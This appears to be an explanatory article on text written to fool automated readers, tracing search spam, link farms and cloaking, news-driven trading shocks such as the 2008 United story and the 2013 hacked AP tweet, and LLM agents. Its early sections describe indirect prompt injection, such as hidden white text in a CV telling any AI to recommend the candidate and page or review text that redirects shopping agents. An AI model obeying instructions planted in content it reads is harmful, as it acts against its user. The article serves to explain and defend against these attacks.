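# Content written to exploit automated readers, in markets and on the web

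## What does it mean to write for an automated reader?

An automated reader is any program that takes in text written by other people and ranks, scores, summarises or acts on it. Examples include search engines, software that rates news stories for stock traders, and chatbots that search the web before answering. Most people who write with such programs in mind only want their pages to be easy to find. Adversarial content is text published to make an automated reader do something its operator or user would not want, such as ranking a worthless page first or selling a share because of an event that never happened.

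### From page to action

Automated readers all follow roughly the same steps, whatever their purpose. They fetch a document, strip it down to text or something close to it, rank or score what is left, and act on the result.

Google describes its search engine as working in three stages. In the first, crawling, programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. They run each page through a recent version of the Chrome browser, because many sites load their text with scripts. In the second stage, indexing, software analyses the words on the page, its title and the "alt" descriptions attached to images, and picks one representative from each group of near-identical pages. In the third stage, the engine responds to a query by selecting matching pages and ordering them by what Google says are "hundreds of factors", including the searcher's language and location. The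 effect is mild, since the engine moves a page up or down a list and a person still chooses what to click.

News analytics software scores news articles for relevance and tone within a fraction of a second, and vendors sell the scores to traders. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes how RavenPack, one of the main vendors, scores every article on the Dow Jones Newswire. RavenPack's algorithm identifies the companies mentioned and gives each a relevance score from 0 to 100. A company that announces a takeover scores 100, while the bank advising on the deal typically scores around 20. A second score runs from 0 for bad news to 100 for good news, with 50 as neutral. Subscribers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears. RavenPack recommended filtering for a relevance of 90 or more, so a trading program that followed the advice would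 ignore a story scored 85 and might trade on one scored 95. Raw headlines arrive faster, and LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, advertises a headline feed for machines with a delay of under 3 milliseconds.

The other two readers are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to read and write ordinary language. An LLM generates its output from whatever text is in its input. An AI search engine retrieves web pages relevant to a question, adds their text to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a further step, "query fan-out", in which the model turns one question into several searches. Somebody who asks how to fix a weedy lawn may set off one search for herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.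 A writer who wants to influence the answer therefore has to get a page retrieved and then get the model to use it. Google's retrieval step relies on its ordinary search ranking, so the old techniques for climbing that ranking still matter.

An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it search, buy, trade or send messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The model writes a request to a search tool, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until the agent buys a ticket or stops without buying one. The distinction between an agent and an AI search engine is not strict. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) counts both as "LLM web agents", along with small custom tools that only extract product data from shop listings.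 Agents in finance follow the same pattern. The trading agent built for *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) takes in a day's prices and technical indicators, news and social media posts, and returns an order to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

The form in which a web page reaches the model matters a good deal. Khodayari and colleagues tested four forms: plain text with the markup removed, the page's HTML, the server's full response including technical headers that no browser displays, and a structured snapshot of the page after a browser has drawn it. According to Google, browser agents may also work from screenshots or from the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers.

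### False claims, gamed signals and injected instructions

There are three ways to exploit a reader of this kind.

A false claim is a fabricated statement that the reader takes as evidence. *Example: a social media post reports the arrest of a chief executive whom nobody has arrested.*

A gamed signal is a feature that the reader uses as a proxy for quality or meaning, produced for its effect on the reader. *Example: a plumber's page lists two hundred towns the plumber has never worked in, so that it will match searches for all of them.*

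An injected instruction is a command placed in content so that a language model will obey it as if it came from the user. For example, a job applicant might add a line of white text to a CV telling any AI system to recommend the candidate. Security researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker puts the command in a document instead of giving it to the model directly.

Injected instructions can work because LLM applications combine the developer's instructions and the text of a stranger's web page into one stretch of natural language. Khodayari and colleagues point out that nothing reliably marks where the first ends and the second begins. Older search engines and news analytics do not have this weakness, since they have no natural-language instructions to override.

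False claims are a different problem from commands. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two websites that offer airline tickets for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the refund is a lie, both sites are trying to trick an agent into a bad purchase, but software that looks for commands will miss the second site because it contains none. If the refund is real, a good agent should buy the ticket. The wording doesn't show whether the refund is real, so somebody has to check whether the seller pays it.

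Wang and Saxena make the same distinction for trading agents. An agent instructed to trade on news is still following its instructions when it trades on invented news.

Real attacks often mix the types. For example, a fabricated story that opens with "BREAKING" and names a source in the first line uses gamed signals to strengthen a false claim. Wang and Saxena found that their agent's response depended heavily on cues like these.

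### Why the same text can fool a program and not a person

People fall for false news and bad adverts too, so some of this vulnerability isn't specific to machines. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at spotting deception from surface features. But people can consider who is speaking and check other sources. Automated readers often skip these checks, and they have some weaknesses of their own.

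Automated readers receive text that people never see. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) describes a web page as one document with two channels, a visible one for people and a wider one for machines. It is normal for the machine channel to contain extra text, such as image descriptions for blind visitors. Attackers can add their own text there with simple methods, such as white text on a white background, letters of size zero, or a paragraph positioned off the edge of the screen. When software reduces the page to plain text, it discards the styling that would have revealed the trick, so the hidden sentence looks like all the others. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed injected instructions most often when they received plain text.

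The same flattening hides who wrote each part of a page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that a modern page combines its owner's content with advertisements and embedded services from third parties that the owner may not know in advance. A visitor can often tell a customer review from the shop's own description by its position on the page, but an agent may receive the two as consecutive lines. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* notes that anyone who can post a review or a comment can put text in front of the agent, which greatly widens the set of possible attackers.

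Automated readers are also vulnerable because they rely on proxies. A program cannot directly measure whether a page is useful or a story is important, so it measures something that usually accompanies those qualities. RavenPack's software, for example, gave a company a relevance score of at least 90 if its name was in the headline and the algorithm could not classify the story any further. This rule is sensible for articles that journalists write for people, but less so once a writer knows the rule and can choose the headline.

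Speed is another weakness, because a product that sells reactions within a third of a second leaves no time for an editor or compliance officer to check the content first. Wang and Saxena estimate that when a false Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House hit the stock market in 2013, a supervised trading desk had about three minutes to notice. An autonomous agent takes its position without waiting for anyone. This weakness varies a lot between readers. The user of an AI search engine can still open the links and disagree with the answer, but an agent with a payment card may already have spent the money.

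Finally, many copies of a program read a text the same way. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces to a formal model by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). In that model, when many decision-makers share one scoring rule, their mistakes coincide. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when agents built on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions, their errors had a correlation ρ of about 0.68. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, by the standard formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for the number of independent opinions among N correlated ones.

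Switching vendors may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate the similarity, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasters would show some positive correlation. Neither study fed its models adversarial text. Still, when identical copies of a model read the same feed, a post that influences one will tend to influence the rest at the same moment, and more uniformly than it would any human audience.

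### Optimization, accidents and order-book tricks

Plenty of writing for machines is harmless or useful. For example, a restaurant can help people find its opening hours by publishing them in a format that search engines can parse. Google distinguishes this from spam mainly by purpose, defining spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its search systems. Hidden text is therefore acceptable if it helps people who use screen readers, but it violates the policy if its only purpose is to influence ranking. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google explicitly extended these policies to AI-written answers on 15 May 2026. That same month, Google (2026) announced its guide to AI search, in which it tells site owners that they don't need special files or a special writing style for AI systems.

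Purpose is hard to use as a test because nobody can observe it directly. A company might write a separate page for each way a customer could phrase a question. Google treats this as abuse if the company did it primarily to manipulate rankings or AI responses, but the pages could look the same whatever the purpose. Google's rule also applies only to its own product. A broader test is whether the reader's operator or user would object if they knew why the text was there. This easily settles the cases of the restaurant and the plumber, but it leaves many others unclear, including much of what marketers sell as generative engine optimization (GEO), which means editing content so that AI search engines cite or recommend it more.

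From the outside, an automated reader's mistake can look exactly like an attack. Von Beschwitz and colleagues studied articles that an early version of RavenPack's software had wrongly marked as highly relevant to a company, through no fault of the writers. Share prices moved in response and corrected after about 30 seconds. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) call such distortions small in the published version of the study.

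Schlichtkrull orders false documents by intent, from rumours that aren't meant to fool anyone, through satire and disinformation, to "botbait", which is disinformation made specifically for AI agents. A program that takes a satirical article literally is fooled even though the writer didn't intend it. Botbait can also be sympathetic, as with the fake listings he mentions on online marketplaces, which warn human shoppers away and are meant to catch automated buyers.

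Writing for an automated reader is different from order-book manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they execute, to give a false picture of demand. Spoofing deceives trading programs but contains no text, and Wang and Saxena exclude it from their study as an attack on the mechanics of the exchange. LLMs have blurred this distinction because they take in numbers as text. One of Wang and Saxena's own attacks is a post that imitates a panel of technical indicators without altering the actual market data.

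Injected instructions that site owners use in self-defence are the hardest to classify. Khodayari and colleagues found many of them. Some site owners tell AI crawlers not to reuse the personal details on a page. Others use sign-up forms to ask any AI to include a particular word in its response, which exposes automated applicants. The crawler's operator would not want its model to obey, so these instructions are adversarial content in the strict sense, though many people would side with the site owner.

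## How did web pages come to be written for search engines?

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of editing pages and links so that a site ranks higher in search results. Much of it is harmless. The harmful part, search spam, gets pages higher rankings than they merit and is almost as old as web search. Spammers changed their methods as search engines changed the signals they used to rank pages.

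### Keywords and hidden text

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words. A standard measure called TFIDF multiplies how often a word occurs on a page by how rare it is across the collection. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005), a catalogue of spamming techniques, gives a simplified example. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, its frequency is 6/30 = 0.2. If 4 of the 40 documents in the collection contain the word, its rarity is 40/4 = 10. The page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the query "apple". A page's owner has little influence over a word's rarity but can easily repeat the word. Adding 30 more copies of "apple" raises its frequency to 36/60 = 0.6 and the page's score to 6.

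Some spammers repeated popular search terms on a page to raise its ranking, a practice called keyword stuffing. Others instead pasted in whole dictionaries so that a page would match thousands of unusual queries. Few pages match a rare word, so even a poor match could appear near the top.

Stuffed pages looked absurd to visitors, so spammers hid the extra words. They set the text in the same colour as the background or put it in the page's meta tags, which hold descriptions that browsers do not display. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which described their prototype, Google's founders Brin and Page wrote that numerous companies already specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. They also thought metadata had largely failed because people abused any text that visitors could not see.

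Search engines responded by giving meta tags little weight or ignoring them. Spammers then moved their keywords into text that looked more natural. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use the term "weaving" for copying a news article and inserting keywords at random points, which defeats a filter that looks for plain repetition. Phrase stitching means joining sentences from several sources to make a page that matches queries on all of their subjects.

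Machine-made text of this kind differs statistically from ordinary writing. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) used such differences to train a classifier. The data were 17,168 pages that people had already judged, of which 2,364 (13.8%) were spam. The classifier caught 2,037 of the spam pages (86.2%) and missed 327. It misjudged 526 pages in total, so the other 199 must have been legitimate, about 1.3% of all the legitimate pages. That error rate is low for a laboratory test, but a search engine that deleted pages on this basis alone would lose about 1.3 million of every 100 million legitimate pages.

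Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three other estimates of how much of the web was spam, from crawls in 2002 and 2003: 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites. The 18% figure reflects prominent sites more than typical ones, because the sample took equal numbers of sites from 20 bands of popularity, although the top band contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina themselves guessed that 10–15% of the web's content was spam, and noted that people disagree about what counts.

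### PageRank and the link farm

Brin and Page wanted a signal that a page's owner could not simply type in. Their answer was PageRank, which scores a page by the links that other pages make to it and gives more weight to links from pages that score well themselves. In the notation of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, the score p of a page A is

p(A) = c × [sum of p(T)/out(T) over all pages T that link to A] + (1 − c)/N

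where out(T) is the number of links on page T, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is a "damping factor", usually 0.85. (Brin and Page's original version has 1 − c as its last term instead of (1 − c)/N. This multiplies every score by N and leaves the order unchanged.)

The formula can be understood as describing somebody who surfs the web at random. At each step the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the average score is 1/N.

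A link from an obscure page adds little to the target's PageRank, so PageRank is harder to fake than a word count. But every page on the web receives the last term, (1 − c)/N, even one that a spammer has just created. A link farm is a group of pages built to collect those small amounts and pass them to a single target.

*Link Spam Alliances* works out the best design. Each of k boosting pages links only to the target, and the target links back to them. Suppose that nobody outside links to the farm. Write p for the target's score and b for the score of each boosting page. A boosting page receives 1/k of what the target passes on, and the target receives everything that the boosting pages pass on:

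b = cp/k + (1 − c)/N

p = ckb + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore

p = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / ((1 − c²)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, this comes to 0.15 × 851 / 0.2775, or about 460, divided by N. The target scores about 460 times as much as the average page, even though no outside page links to it. Ten thousand boosting pages would raise its score to about 4,600 times the average. The links back to the boosting pages return score that would otherwise be lost. Without them, the farm of 1,000 pages would give its target only about 128 times the average.

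Spammers can raise their scores further by cooperating. Suppose two spammers, each with a farm of 1,000 pages, link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links to the boosting pages, whose own scores don't matter. By the paper's formula, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average. Larger alliances can produce conflicts of interest. In one example, the targets of ten farms, ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 pages, link to one another in a ring. The owner of the largest farm would do better alone, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that such an owner might leave or charge the others in return for staying.

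According to *Web Spam Taxonomy*, farms became common after the prices of domain names and hosting fell dramatically. Building one had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier. Spammers also collected links from real sites. They posted links in blog comments, bought expired domains that other sites still linked to, and set up "honey pots", useful pages, such as copies of Unix manuals, that also contained hidden links to spam.

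### How TrustRank removes the gain

In 1998, Brin and Page suggested that restricting the random jump to a chosen page or group of pages could make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) developed this idea into a method for separating reputable sites from spam.

In TrustRank, people first check a small number of "seed" sites by hand. The algorithm then computes PageRank, but divides the random jump among the approved seeds only. Trust spreads from the seeds along links. Each page divides the trust it passes on among the pages it links to, and the amount shrinks by the factor c at every step. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

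In the link farm, this change removes (1 − c)/N from both equations. They become b = cp/k and p = ckb, which together give p = c²p. Since c is less than 1, the only solution is p = 0. The thousand boosting pages now add nothing to p, and neither would a million.

The spammer can still gain from outside links. If λ is the total trust that reaches the target from other people's pages, the target's score is cλ/(1 − c²), or about 3.06λ. So a spammer who obtains one of fifty links on a trusted page ends up with about 6% of that page's trust. The number of boosting pages does not appear in the formula, so having more than one does not raise the score. To raise it further, the spammer has to get more links from sites that the seeds lead to.

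Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they looked for sites whose links led to many others. This search turned up a lot of spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory, with all its links. After discarding sites that no major directory listed, the team examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. They accepted only sites where an identifiable institution or company controlled the content.

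They then judged a separate sample of 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable, and compared the PageRank and TrustRank rankings. Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank band were spam, while the top five TrustRank bands contained virtually none. Spam sites from that PageRank band ranked an average of seven bands lower under TrustRank.

TrustRank was much less useful further down the ranking. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero whether they were good or bad. A link from a good message board to a spam site still carried trust. One researcher did all the labelling himself, though he had first watched search-company experts at work. The team also ran the algorithm on a stored copy of the web, so spammers had no chance to adapt to it.

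The same calculation can expose link farms directly. *Link Spam Alliances* describes a measure called relative spam mass, the share of a page's PageRank that disappears when only known good pages receive the random jump. For the isolated farm above, relative spam mass is 100%. The researchers used the measure to pick out 25,000 suspicious sites from the AltaVista data, and around 95% were targets of very large link farms.

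### Cloaking and hacked sites

Word spam and link spam leave traces that a human inspector can see. Spammers can hide these traces by cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to a search engine's crawler and another to human visitors. The spammer's server can recognise a crawler by its internet address or by the name it sends with each request. *Web Spam Taxonomy* suggested that crawlers counter this by presenting themselves as ordinary browsers.

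Spammers found ways around that too. Some used a script to send visitors to a different page, because crawlers at the time did not run scripts. By late 2013, sellers of counterfeit fashion were using a more elaborate version, which Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) call iframe cloaking in *Search + Seizure*. The server often sends the same code to everybody. In a browser, the code opens a shop in a frame that covers the whole window, while a crawler that does not render the page finds only the keywords underneath. To detect this, a search engine must run the scripts and render the page in full, which takes much more computing than downloading text. Google's crawler now renders pages, as the first section described.

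A spammer who breaks into an established site and adds pages to it gains the site's standing with search engines, which a new domain lacks. Cloaking helps hide the break-in. Many hacked sites in the counterfeit trade redirected only visitors who arrived from a search results page, so an owner who typed in the address would see nothing unusual.

These operations could be large. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues (2011) dissected an attack that used over 5,000 domains to spread malware through results for popular searches and drew more than 81,000 visits. But the influential network of hacked sites that Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated in *Juice* was modest in size, and its membership changed slowly. They took this as a sign that its operators faced little opposition.

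### Content farms and rented space

Content farms were companies that paid freelancers small sums to write articles on whatever people were searching for. Many of the articles were nearly useless, but they were original and didn't rely on hidden text or hacked sites. Earlier filters had little to detect because the problem was the quality of the writing.

Google responded in February 2011 with Panda, a change to its ranking system meant to push down low-quality sites. Google said it noticeably affected about 12% of queries in the United States. In April 2012 Google released Penguin, which targeted keyword stuffing and manipulative links and, by Google's account, affected about 3% of English queries. Both figures are shares of queries whose results changed, so they don't measure how much spam disappeared.

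Ranking systems that favour established sites also make space on those sites valuable. A newspaper with a strong reputation can let another company publish coupons or product recommendations under its domain, and those pages may rank far better than they would on their own. Fortune (2024) calls the companies that exploit legitimate sites this way "SEO parasites". The practice undermines an explicit assumption of TrustRank's designers, who chose seed sites where a known institution controlled the content. They left sites that host personal pages out of their evaluation because too many different people wrote for them, and a newspaper that rents out a section becomes more like those sites.

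In March 2024 Google banned three more practices in its spam policies. The first was mass-producing pages to win rankings, whether people or software write them. The second was buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation, a technique that *Web Spam Taxonomy* had described in 2005. The third was publishing third-party pages on a reputable site to exploit that site's ranking, a ban Google began enforcing in May. That November it clarified that supervision by the host site would not excuse this practice. By Google's own measure, its changes that spring reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%.

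### How search spam paid

The economics are best documented in the trade in counterfeit luxury goods, which Wang and colleagues studied. A copy of a handbag that retails for $2,400 might cost $20 to make and sell for $250. The sellers marketed mainly through search. When the researchers typed "cheap louis vuitton" into Google, seven of the ten results led to counterfeit shops.

From November 2013 to July 2014, the team ran daily Google searches for 100 phrases in each of 16 product categories and examined the top 100 results. They recorded 2.7 million spam results, which led through 27,000 hacked or purpose-built "doorway" sites to 7,484 shops. In the five worst-affected categories, spam peaked at 31% to 42% of the top 100 results.

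The researchers estimated a shop's sales by placing test orders there on different dates and comparing the order numbers. If the first order was number 500 and a later one was number 620, about 120 people had started an order in between. The method overestimates sales because a shop assigned the number before the customer paid.

One shop selling fake Chanel goods had left its visitor statistics open to the public. It received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and about one in 151 led to an order, which implies roughly 620 orders. If each had been for a $250 bag that cost $20 to make, the shop would have made about $140,000, or around $1.50 per visit, before shipping, marketing and other costs. The bag prices come from a general example, not this shop's accounts, so this is only a rough indication of why the traffic was worth competing for.

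Shipping records suggest that the whole trade was substantial. A supplier that worked with one of the larger spam campaigns let customers look up parcels on its website, and the researchers retrieved more than 279,000 records covering about nine months. About 256,000 parcels had arrived, and authorities had seized around 19,000, mostly in the destination country.

Other spammers make money through affiliate marketing, in which a website earns a commission when a visitor follows one of its links and buys something. The publisher needs a page that ranks well for searches by people who are about to spend money, but does not need a product of its own. According to Fortune, scammers use affiliate links to sell worthless products through useless sites that have reached the top of Google's results.

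### What seizures, labels and demotions did

Luxury brands went to court to seize the domain names of the counterfeiters' shops, while Google lowered the ranking of spam pages or attached a warning that a site might be hacked. Wang and colleagues could observe both responses and what happened to orders.

Two firms acting for brands seized almost 40,000 domains in a little over two years. During the study, however, the researchers saw only 290 seizures among the 7,484 shops in their search results, or 3.9%. When one campaign lost the domain of its British Abercrombie shop to a seizure in February 2014, new orders there slowed immediately but did not stop, because the campaign redirected the shop's traffic. Orders at its other shops continued as before.

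The costs favoured the spammers. A new domain cost a few dollars and could rank well within 24 hours, while seizing one legally cost 50 to 100 times as much. Most brands filed their cases in batches, months apart. The fake Chanel shop had already moved to a second domain when the brand seized its first on 11 July 2014. Brands could have gone after the doorway sites instead, but there were far more of them, and many were hacked sites with innocent owners.

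Google's warning labels appeared on only 2.5% of the spam results, partly because Google usually labelled a site's home page but not its other pages. Labelling every page on the labelled sites would have covered about 49% more results. Where the researchers could date a label, the doorway had typically been operating for two to four weeks before Google labelled it, long enough to bring in many customers.

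The evidence for demotion is stronger, though not conclusive. Search results from a large campaign that the researchers call KEY dropped sharply in mid-December 2013. Orders fell soon afterwards, and its shops later stopped processing payments. This is consistent with demotion working, but the researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages, the labels had put customers off, or the campaign had simply stopped promoting itself. Removing spam from the first page of results was apparently not enough. In March 2014, a campaign called MOONKIS had almost no results in the top 10 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders remained high.

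Wang and colleagues used a classifier to assign shops and doorways to the groups behind them, and found that just 52 campaigns accounted for 58% of the spam results. When they bought goods from 16 shops, three banks processed all the payments. A shop can replace a domain in minutes, but finding another bank is presumably harder. They suggested payment processing as a target for future work but did not test it.

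### Product reviews and the remaining spam

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Affiliate marketing pays well in this part of the web. Only a small share of the web's product reviews used it, but most of those in the search results did. On average, higher-ranked pages were more heavily optimized, contained more affiliate links and showed signs of poorer writing.

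404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* makes a broader claim than the study's design supports. One year of data on product reviews cannot show how results compare with those of 2010, or whether searches for train times or medical advice have become worse. The correlation with rank also doesn't prove that optimization caused the high rankings, since a site that earns commissions can afford other investments that might raise its rank. The study provides better evidence of how search engines and optimizers adjust to each other. Bevendorff and colleagues repeatedly saw review spam drop out of the results and then return.

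This pattern makes it hard to credit any one ranking update with a lasting reduction in spam. It is also a reason to judge countermeasures by how much money and effort a spammer needs to recover. Domain seizures mostly moved the spam to other domains, since a replacement cost a few dollars and was often ready in advance. Search engines ended one trick by ignoring meta tags, but spammers could put the same keywords in the visible text with little effort.

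Link analysis that starts from trusted sites probably raised spammers' costs more. Extra pages are worthless by themselves under this method, so spammers must get links or space from reputable sites by hacking a site, buying an old domain or paying a publisher. Each of these costs more than registering a new domain. Rendering pages in full makes cloaking harder for a similar reason, though the search engine bears part of the expense. There is little direct evidence about spammers' budgets, so this ranking of countermeasures rests mainly on prices and on how quickly campaigns recovered.

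Even a successful countermeasure protects only the automated readers that use it. Websites used white text on a white background to manipulate search rankings 25 years ago, and Search Engine Journal reports that people now put it in CVs and court filings to influence language models.

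## What happened when trading programs began to read the news?

False news can move a share price within minutes, whereas search spam earns nothing until the page has climbed the rankings and attracted visitors. By the late 2000s, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were selling news in a form that trading programs could use. Then, in 2009, the technology company Streambase began letting its clients feed tweets into their programs (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*).

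Some trading programs read text and trade on it. Many more watch only prices and orders, and sell when others are selling. These programs will join a sell-off whoever started it, so a sudden fall after a false story doesn't show that any program read the story.

### An old bankruptcy story, September 2008

In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. Almost six years later, the article turned up in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Google's software found it there, and Google said it did not know why the article was on the list.

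*Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's account of what its software did. The Google News crawler visited the newspaper's business page at 1:17 a.m. New York time on Sunday 7 September and found no United story. Nineteen minutes later it found a new link and followed it. The article had no dateline, but the top of the page showed that day's date, so the software indexed the story as new. The story became searchable on Google News but did not appear on its headline pages.

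For about 33 hours nothing happened. Then, on Monday morning, a researcher at Income Securities Advisors found the article while searching the web for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to subscribers through Bloomberg terminals, the data screens many traders use. CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) argues that this summary did far more to crash the price than the error on the web.

The timeline below combines CJR's account with prices from *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a 2009 study by Carvalho, Klagge and Moench for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

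| New York time, 8 September 2008 | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | The researcher's headline reaches Bloomberg terminals | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | A steep fall begins | |
| 10:59 | Bloomberg News reports the fall, without a cause | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading in the stock | about $8 |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
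| 4:00 | The market closes | $10.92 |

The low was 76% below the previous close of $12.30. It wiped about $1.2 billion off a company that had been worth $1.6 billion.

The crawler mistook the page's date for the article's. The researcher then missed a clue in the text, which gave United's share price as 97 cents when the stock was trading at around $12. Most of the traders who sold had probably seen only a headline on a terminal they trusted.

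Little evidence suggests that trading programs read the story themselves. The steep fall came four minutes after the headline, which is slow for software but about right for people who read a headline, hesitate and sell. Programs that follow prices may well have sped up the fall. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li, which found that investors traded aggressively and more often that morning, though not in larger amounts. That pattern fits automated trading, but people in a hurry could have produced it too.

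CJR says Bloomberg News published the first denial at 11:06, while Carvalho and colleagues put the first denial at 11:16. Either way, the price had recovered much of its loss by 11:07. Some buyers must have worked out that the story was wrong, or decided that $3 was too cheap even for an airline in trouble.

### How long the false story lasted

By the next day every major newspaper had explained the mistake, yet United's shares stayed low. They fell as far as $9.12 on the Thursday. The price alone doesn't show that the false story was still having an effect, because oil prices and the rest of the market were moving too. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated what the shares would have done without the story, using this model:

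r(U) − r = c + β₁[r(M) − r] + β₂[r(A) − r] + β₃[r(O) − r] + e

Here r(U) is the return on United's stock and r is the interest rate on a safe asset. The other three returns are for the S&P 500 (M), an airline index (A) and crude oil (O). Each β measures how strongly United's shares usually moved with one of these factors, c is a constant, and e is the part of the return the model doesn't explain. The researchers fitted the model to prices at 15-minute intervals from March 2008 to the last trading day before the episode. It explained about 40% of the variation. They then used the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil after 8 September to predict United's share price.

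United's shares closed more than two standard errors below the model's prediction in each of the first three trading sessions, a larger gap than the model's usual errors would explain. They came back to within one standard error in the sixth session and matched the prediction in the seventh. The average gap from Tuesday to Friday of the first week was 19%, or roughly $300 million for a company worth $1.6 billion.

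The researchers looked for an explanation but did not find one. If the scare had driven traders away from the stock, the gap between its buying and selling prices should have stayed wide, but it was close to normal the next day. If investors had become more wary of all news about United, its returns should have become unusually volatile, but they did not. The episode also fell in the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and United had recently arranged financing with a bank closely involved with Lehman, but adding financial-sector shares to the model made almost no difference.

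Shares in four other airlines, American, Continental, Delta and US Airways, fell by 26% to 32% at their worst that morning, and they too took several days to return to their predicted levels.

This evidence comes from one morning in a month when investors were exceptionally nervous, and the model leaves more than half of the stock's ordinary movement unexplained. But two earlier hoaxes had similar results, at least on the day. In 1999 a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of PairGain Technologies. The stock rose by more than 30% and closed 10.3% up, even though the fraud had been exposed before the close. In 2000 a false press release about Emulex sent its shares down by more than 58%, and they closed 6.5% down. Carvalho and colleagues point out that price moves caused by hoaxes should, if anything, reverse more completely than those caused by accidents, because a fraudster who has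 bet on a fall has to buy the shares back to collect the profit, which pushes the price up again.

### The White House tweet, April 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell from about 1,578 when the tweet appeared to 1,563.03 by 1:10, a drop of just under 1%, according to Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013), in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*. Other news reports put the loss in market value at $134 billion to $140 billion.

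People ended the episode quickly. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) gives the times of the first clear denials. At 1:10:02 an Associated Press reporter tweeted that the account had been hacked, and four seconds later a correspondent in the White House basement posted that it seemed to have been hacked. The S&P 500 recovered within about three minutes.

Unlike the United story, this was an attack. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. In 2016 prosecutors accused two Syrian men of a hacking conspiracy that included the tweet, according to *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia. The charges listed there include a terrorism hoax and unauthorized access to computers, but nothing about trading on the market's fall. Both men were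 still at large when prosecutors indicted them two years later, according to The Washington Times (2018). If the allegations are right, the hackers wanted to embarrass enemies of the Syrian government, and the market's reaction may have been a side effect.

### Did machines or people sell first?

Many traders immediately blamed machines. In Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the head of an online brokerage says people could not have sold so fast. A market analyst argues in the same article that professional investors would have looked for confirmation from Bloomberg or Reuters before selling. Some traders did check whether the news was true. Wang, Kisling and Lam describe one on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange who phoned a client two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and could see nothing wrong.

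The tweet also contained words that a trading program could easily pick up. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which sold machine-readable news, told Dawn that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but that adding "White House" made a combination no program could miss. His own service left Twitter out of its feeds because tweets contained too much noise and too little context. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, goes further and states as fact that a keyword program set off the fall. Programmers told him that such software was simple and that a small firm could have run it. However, nobody had traced the trades, and he reports that regulators had not identified the firm, so his claim was an inference from how such programs work.

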